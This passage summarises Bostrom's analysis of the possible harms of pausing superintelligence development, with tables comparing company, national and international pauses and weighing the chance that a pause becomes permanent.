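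Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped more. If campaigners predict disaster and none comes, people may ignore the next warning. Badly written rules could load safety researchers with paperwork without reducing the danger. Countries might accuse each other of cheating, and some campaigners might turn violent. A pause could also cause a recession or leave behind a powerful surveillance system. Bostrom gives no probabilities for these harms, and many of them are reasons to design a pause well rather than to reject one. He also grants that a failed campaign could still bring more money for safety research.

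The dangers depend on who does the pausing:

| Kind of pause | What would end it | Main danger, according to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company slows down | A rival catches up | It lasts only a few months |
| One government imposes a moratorium | The government changes its mind | Work moves abroad or to the military |
| Countries agree on a prohibition | The countries agree to lift it | It becomes permanent, or enforcing it leads to tyranny |

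*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would impose the strictest option, and concedes that this would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead. It also concedes that the treaty would create some risk of authoritarian rule, though less than the present course does.

A pause could become permanent without anyone intending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Each generation of leaders might also be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades. In his basic model this wouldn't happen as long as safety research kept succeeding, because even people with seventy years left to live should launch once the risk falls to about 12%. The worry is more serious if research stalls, or if leaders fear blame for a failed launch more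 than blame for deaths from old age.

How much this matters depends on how good the future would be without superintelligence. Suppose launching today carries a 10% risk of extinction, and a pause would cut the risk to 2% but might never end. For someone who cares only about the long-term future and ignores other dangers during the pause, pausing is better if the chance that the pause becomes permanent is below the figure in this table.

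| Value of a future without superintelligence, compared with a successful launch | Highest acceptable chance of a permanent pause |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8% |
| Half as good | 17% |
| At least 90% as good | Any |

Lawmakers could make a permanent pause less likely by passing a ban that expires unless they renew it. But it might expire through neglect while a launch was still dangerous. If the ban continued until every country agreed to lift it, the most pessimistic government could keep it in force forever.
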